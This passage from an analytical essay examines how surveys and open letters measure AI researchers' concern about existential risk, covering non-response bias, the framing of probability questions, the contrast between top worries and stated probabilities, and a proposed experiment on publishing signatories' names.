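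Grace and colleagues also compared respondents with non-respondents on traits they could look up. Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation, had guessed that the survey would attract junior people, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average. This hardly affected the result, because 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 58% of all respondents. People who had been in their field for 20 years or more were somewhat less worried, at 48%. People in industry were also under-represented, but their median was the same as that of academics. Researchers in Asia responded a little less often than average, and respondents with Asian degrees had a higher median, 10%, so correcting for region would raise the overall figure slightly. These checks make a large error from seniority, employer or region unlikely,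 but they can't show whether respondents and non-respondents with the same job and number of citations hold different opinions.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

All the ESPAI questions about extinction asked for a percentage. An experiment on a different group suggests that this format may greatly affect the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the results of its 2022 tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated various threats to humanity. For comparison, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

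In a follow-up, Karger and colleagues showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, points out that the median for extinction from any cause was 750,000 times lower than before.

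People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so 2% looks very small. The same probability looks enormous when it is written as 1 in 50 and compared with the risk from lightning. Someone who thinks that extinction is very unlikely but can't be ruled out may write whatever number looks small on the form. Karger and colleagues introduced the "1 in X" format and the examples together, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the change. Connacher Murphy of the institute replied to Bouchard that the problem lies in measuring low probabilities and shouldn't be confused with the effects of wording in general. That distinction is fair, but many ESPAI respondents may have had a low probability in mind.

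Grace thinks it unlikely that her respondents wrote 5% when they meant a tiny chance. She argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that a person who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. This argument works for people who have a figure in mind, but not for those who have only a feeling and might write 5% on one form and 1 in 100,000 on another without having changed their minds. A better argument for her view comes from the other answers. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least 10%, and it is hard to believe that someone who writes 10% or 50% means a negligible chance.

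She also notes that respondents who had thought more about the subject, and had presumably come across other rare dangers, did not give lower figures. Their median answer to the extinction questions was 9%. But as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think about AI risk a lot because it already worries them. She is right that the low answers aren't necessarily more accurate, since a list of freak accidents can lower an estimate, just as a box asking for a percentage can keep it high.

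AI researchers work with numbers, so they may be less suggestible than the graduates. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's specialists because most had already formed a view. Giving a random half of the next ESPAI sample the "1 in X" version would test this.

### Opinion and forecast

Even a perfectly representative survey of AI researchers might be a poor guide to the future, because researchers are experts in building AI systems, not in predicting what society will do with them. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research in which specialists forecast badly in their own fields. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before they answer. The respondents who had thought little about the subject best protect the survey against the charge of bias, but their estimates are also based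 on the least reasoning.

In the institute's tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI specialists. The superforecasters had earned their reputation for accuracy on questions about the next year or two, so their much lower figure doesn't prove the specialists wrong. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's estimates much, although they had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other.

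Grace answers that the survey shows what researchers believe, whether or not they are right. Like the letters, it refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, even if the respondents are poor forecasters. She recommends reading the figures as rough estimates that call for closer study, and it would be a mistake to treat the 5% median as a measurement of the danger.

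Her answer depends on respondents having a belief to report, and on some subjects they seem not to have a settled one. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they gave 2116. Their answers about existential risk were much more consistent, with medians of 5% or 10% in all four versions of the question, but every version asked for a percentage.

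## Why letters and surveys give different pictures

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that 3.4% of those who answered named existential risk. In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Both results can be accurate, because the first survey asked researchers for their greatest worry and the second asked how likely they thought such an outcome was.

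The UCL team invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 questionnaires, a response rate of 4.3%. The paper's own figure of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 answered the open question, and about 126 mentioned existential risk. The team tried to sort the answers into topics automatically but ended up doing it by hand. Karanam, the main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that "subjective judgment shaped the codes and categories".

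The 3.4% figure depends on how the answers were categorized. The coders put worries about "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, in a separate category with 4.0% of the answers, and "disempowerment" in another with 1.0%. A permanent loss of human control is also an existential risk, so some of those answers belong with the 3.4%. Because one answer could go into several categories, the three together cover between 4.0% and 8.4% of the answers, and more than nine in ten researchers named something else.

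But the survey asked only about people's greatest worry, and no single answer was common. The most frequent, malicious use, came up in 10.6% of the answers, which doesn't mean that the other 89% of AI researchers are unconcerned about it. Karanam's title asks whether researchers are "concerned" about the existential threat, and continues "Our survey suggests not". Inferring a lack of concern from these answers is a milder version of Etzioni's mistake in 2016.

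O'Donovan and colleagues object to the kind of question AI Impacts asks. They argue that surveys about the probability of a catastrophe "mask the uncertainty and diversity that normally characterises scientific research", and that policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public. Their open question has the advantage of not suggesting extinction to people who wouldn't have thought of it. A stated probability can also be less precise than it looks. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% chance of doom stated inside an AI company can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology".

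The complaint that surveys mask uncertainty applies more to headlines than to the survey itself. Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers as well as the medians, and 64% of their respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, which records their uncertainty fairly directly. A question that allows only one worry doesn't record what the respondent would have put second. AI Impacts also argues that any government decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on guesses about its effects, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

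AI Impacts considers UCL's methods worse than its own in most respects. It criticizes the team's first report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), for its low response rate, the lack of any reported effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, the unclear basis for choosing whom to invite, and the apparent exclusion of 20% of completed questionnaires. These are serious weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves "assume some self-selection bias", and the analysis included only a little over half of the people who started the survey. A better response rate might have changed the 3.4% figure, but it would still not have shown how many researchers think extinction is possible.

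### Four kinds of concern

ESPAI's results suggest that people can take extinction seriously and worry more about something else. A random group of 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. These respondents came from the same sample that gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an extremely bad outcome. If they had been asked UCL's question, probably only a few would have answered "extinction".

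Imagine a researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%. Her top worry is misinformation, because she already sees it every day and is sure it will get worse. She signs the Statement on AI Risk because she thinks that even a 5% chance of losing everyone justifies a global effort. She refuses to sign the pause letter because she expects less careful companies to use the six months to catch up. Her views are consistent, but they involve four kinds of concern, and each letter or survey picks up only some of them:

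| Kind of concern | Question | Evidence | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is it? | ESPAI's extinction questions | 5% |
| Priority | How much effort does it deserve? | Statement on AI Risk; ESPAI's question about safety research | A global effort |
| Top worry | What worries you most? | UCL's open question | Misinformation |
| Policy preference | What should companies or governments do? | Pause letter; Statement on Superintelligence; *Pacing the Frontier* | Not a six-month pause |

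Priority and probability can change separately. In 2016, 49% of ESPAI respondents thought that society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, and by 2023 the figure was 70%. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years. (The survey defined safety research as work on any risk from AI, so some of the increase may come from concern about lesser harms.)

In the UCL survey, too, a group's level of worry was a misleading guide to its policy preference. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Yet those who agreed were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The worried people in that group may not be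 the ones who wanted fast development.

### Who takes part

Surveys also differ in whom they reach. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that 78% of AI experts (77% in the results table) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 answers, a response rate of 10%. Most invitees were authors at the NeurIPS conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship Field belonged to.

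The high figure did not come from safety researchers, who made up only 9% of the respondents. Academics, who were two thirds of the sample, agreed with the statement slightly more than the full sample did. But 43% of the sample also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated". The two percentages add up to at least 120%, so at least one respondent in five agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve researchers' attention. But it means that campaigners and sceptics could each cite a figure from the same 111 responses to support their view.

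For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI will take over AI research and so speed up its own progress. They had invited 182 people. They found 15 of the 25 through literature searches and conference workshops, and the other ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Twenty of the 25 regarded the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Interviewees at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while the academics more often expected major obstacles.

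Some interviewees thought that social pressure contributed to this division. Company researchers said that they regularly discussed such scenarios at work and that their leaders encouraged it. A PhD student said that academics who raise them risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher believed that academics feared for their funding. Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that the companies need to impress investors.

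If the accounts of academic life are right, an open letter will miss worried academics who would answer an anonymous survey honestly. Inside the companies, the pressure may work the other way, as it could have with *Pacing the Frontier*. But these accounts are the impressions of a few people who were not chosen at random, and some of what they reported about other groups may be wrong. Interviewees who knew Chinese AI research described widespread scepticism there about runaway progress, whereas ESPAI respondents with Asian degrees gave a higher median risk of extinction or disempowerment than other respondents. These findings could both be true, since the questions differ, but the contrast is a reason to treat the interviewees' reports with caution.

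The larger surveys don't show the same division. In the UCL survey, existential risk was the top worry for about 3% of respondents in both academia and industry, and in ESPAI the two groups had the same median. In Field's survey, the industry respondents were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, though there were only about 18 of them. The most likely explanation is that "industry" in these surveys covers every firm that employs AI researchers, and only a small share of those researchers work at the few companies building the most advanced systems. A survey would have to report results for those companies separately to test what the interviewees described.

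Self-selection can produce a very different sample. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he had co-written. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the questions both before and after the talk. Beforehand, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disempowerment at 50.5% on average. The researchers surveyed in ESPAI had given an average of 16.2% in answer to almost the same question.

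Kestin and Soares don't attribute the whole gap to self-selection. They note that the two populations differed; only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. Their survey question also had people assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". People chose from seven ranges, whereas ESPAI respondents could write any number. Five of the seven ranges lay above 20%, which may have made high answers seem normal. AI had also advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Comparing the audience with the later 2024 wave of ESPAI, published as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, would help only a little with this, because that wave was also more than a year old by the time of the talk.

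### Views on slowing down

Several surveys have asked researchers about the pace of AI, which makes it possible to compare them with the pause letter on policy. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred rate | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
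| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

A six-month pause is a tenth of five years, so a supporter of the pause letter might well have chosen "somewhat slower". Respondents were also told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the worry about less careful rivals. The 35% who preferred slower progress were a substantial minority, but that figure therefore probably overestimates how many respondents would have backed the letter's demand.

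UCL's respondents were somewhat more cautious. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Disagreeing is a weaker position than wanting to slow down, because someone happy with the current speed could also disagree. Among the same respondents, 54% thought that AI has more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the opposite.

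Opposition was clearest when a survey mentioned a halt. AAAI, the association whose Fellows Etzioni had polled, ran a survey for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. The survey had 475 participants, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Seventy percent of them opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, but 82% thought that any AGI developed by a private company should be under public control. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that the majority either didn't support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one. A researcher with the second objection might support a halt that governments could enforce.

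A halt that lasts until safety mechanisms exist is closer to the Statement on Superintelligence than to the six-month pause, yet that statement has by far the most signatures of the three main letters. This is probably because anyone can sign it and the general public favours the idea more than AI researchers do. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 US adults, reported by SiliconANGLE (2025) alongside the statement, 64% wanted work on superhuman AI banned outright or suspended until it is proven safe. The institute also organised the statement, but the contrast with AAAI's 70% is large enough that question wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

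All three surveys of researchers predate the summer of 2025, so they can't show how many researchers would have supported *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, after another year of rapid progress and in response to a much milder request.

### The same text with and without names

Letters and surveys differ in their wording, in who takes part and in whether names are public, so comparing the two can't show how much each difference matters. An experiment could isolate the effect of publishing names. Its organisers would ask a random sample of published AI researchers to endorse the exact text of a letter, such as the Statement on AI Risk. Half, chosen at random, would know that their names would be published if they endorsed it, and the other half would answer anonymously. With the same text and random assignment, any substantial difference in endorsement would have to come from the publicity.

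The Statement on AI Risk has been used as a survey question. Kestin and Soares asked their audience about it before the talk, and 93% agreed. They also cite two earlier polls that used the same wording, in which 70% of 1,001 US voters and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. None of these groups consisted of AI researchers, but the results show how much support for the same sentence can vary depending on who is asked.

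Suppose that 1,000 people answer in each half and about 50% endorse the text. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the halves is then:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

If 50% of people endorsed the statement anonymously and 40% did so under their own names, the organisers could be confident that publicity had discouraged some people from endorsing it. But a difference of three points could easily be due to chance.

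The researchers should learn which half they are in only after agreeing to take part. Otherwise the prospect of publicity would discourage some from answering, and the two halves would no longer be alike. For the same reason, anyone in either half who leaves after seeing the text should count as not endorsing it. The organisers could show the pause letter to another random group to see how much support depends on the text. They could also ask everyone afterwards for a probability and a top worry. The answers would show how many researchers resemble the imagined one who fears misinformation most but signs the statement. ESPAI and the UCL survey can't show this because each asked only some of these questions.

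Non-response would remain a problem. At ESPAI's response rate of 15%, the organisers would need to invite about 13,300 people to get 2,000 answers, and they would not learn the opinions of the other 11,300. Comparing the two halves would still show how publicity affected those who took part, but the level of support in the whole field would be as uncertain as it is now.

To reduce that uncertainty, the organisers could pick 300 of the non-respondents at random and keep contacting them until, say, 200 had answered. The gap between the lowest and highest possible levels of support would then shrink from 85 percentage points to about 28, plus up to five points of sampling error at each end. AI Impacts has suggested paying some people much more than its usual $50 to measure the effect on response, and a commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* proposed inviting only about 4,000 people and offering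 each $100. Money may not be enough, and personal emails brought Müller and Bostrom very few extra answers, so the organisers would probably also need phone calls or requests from colleagues the researchers trust.
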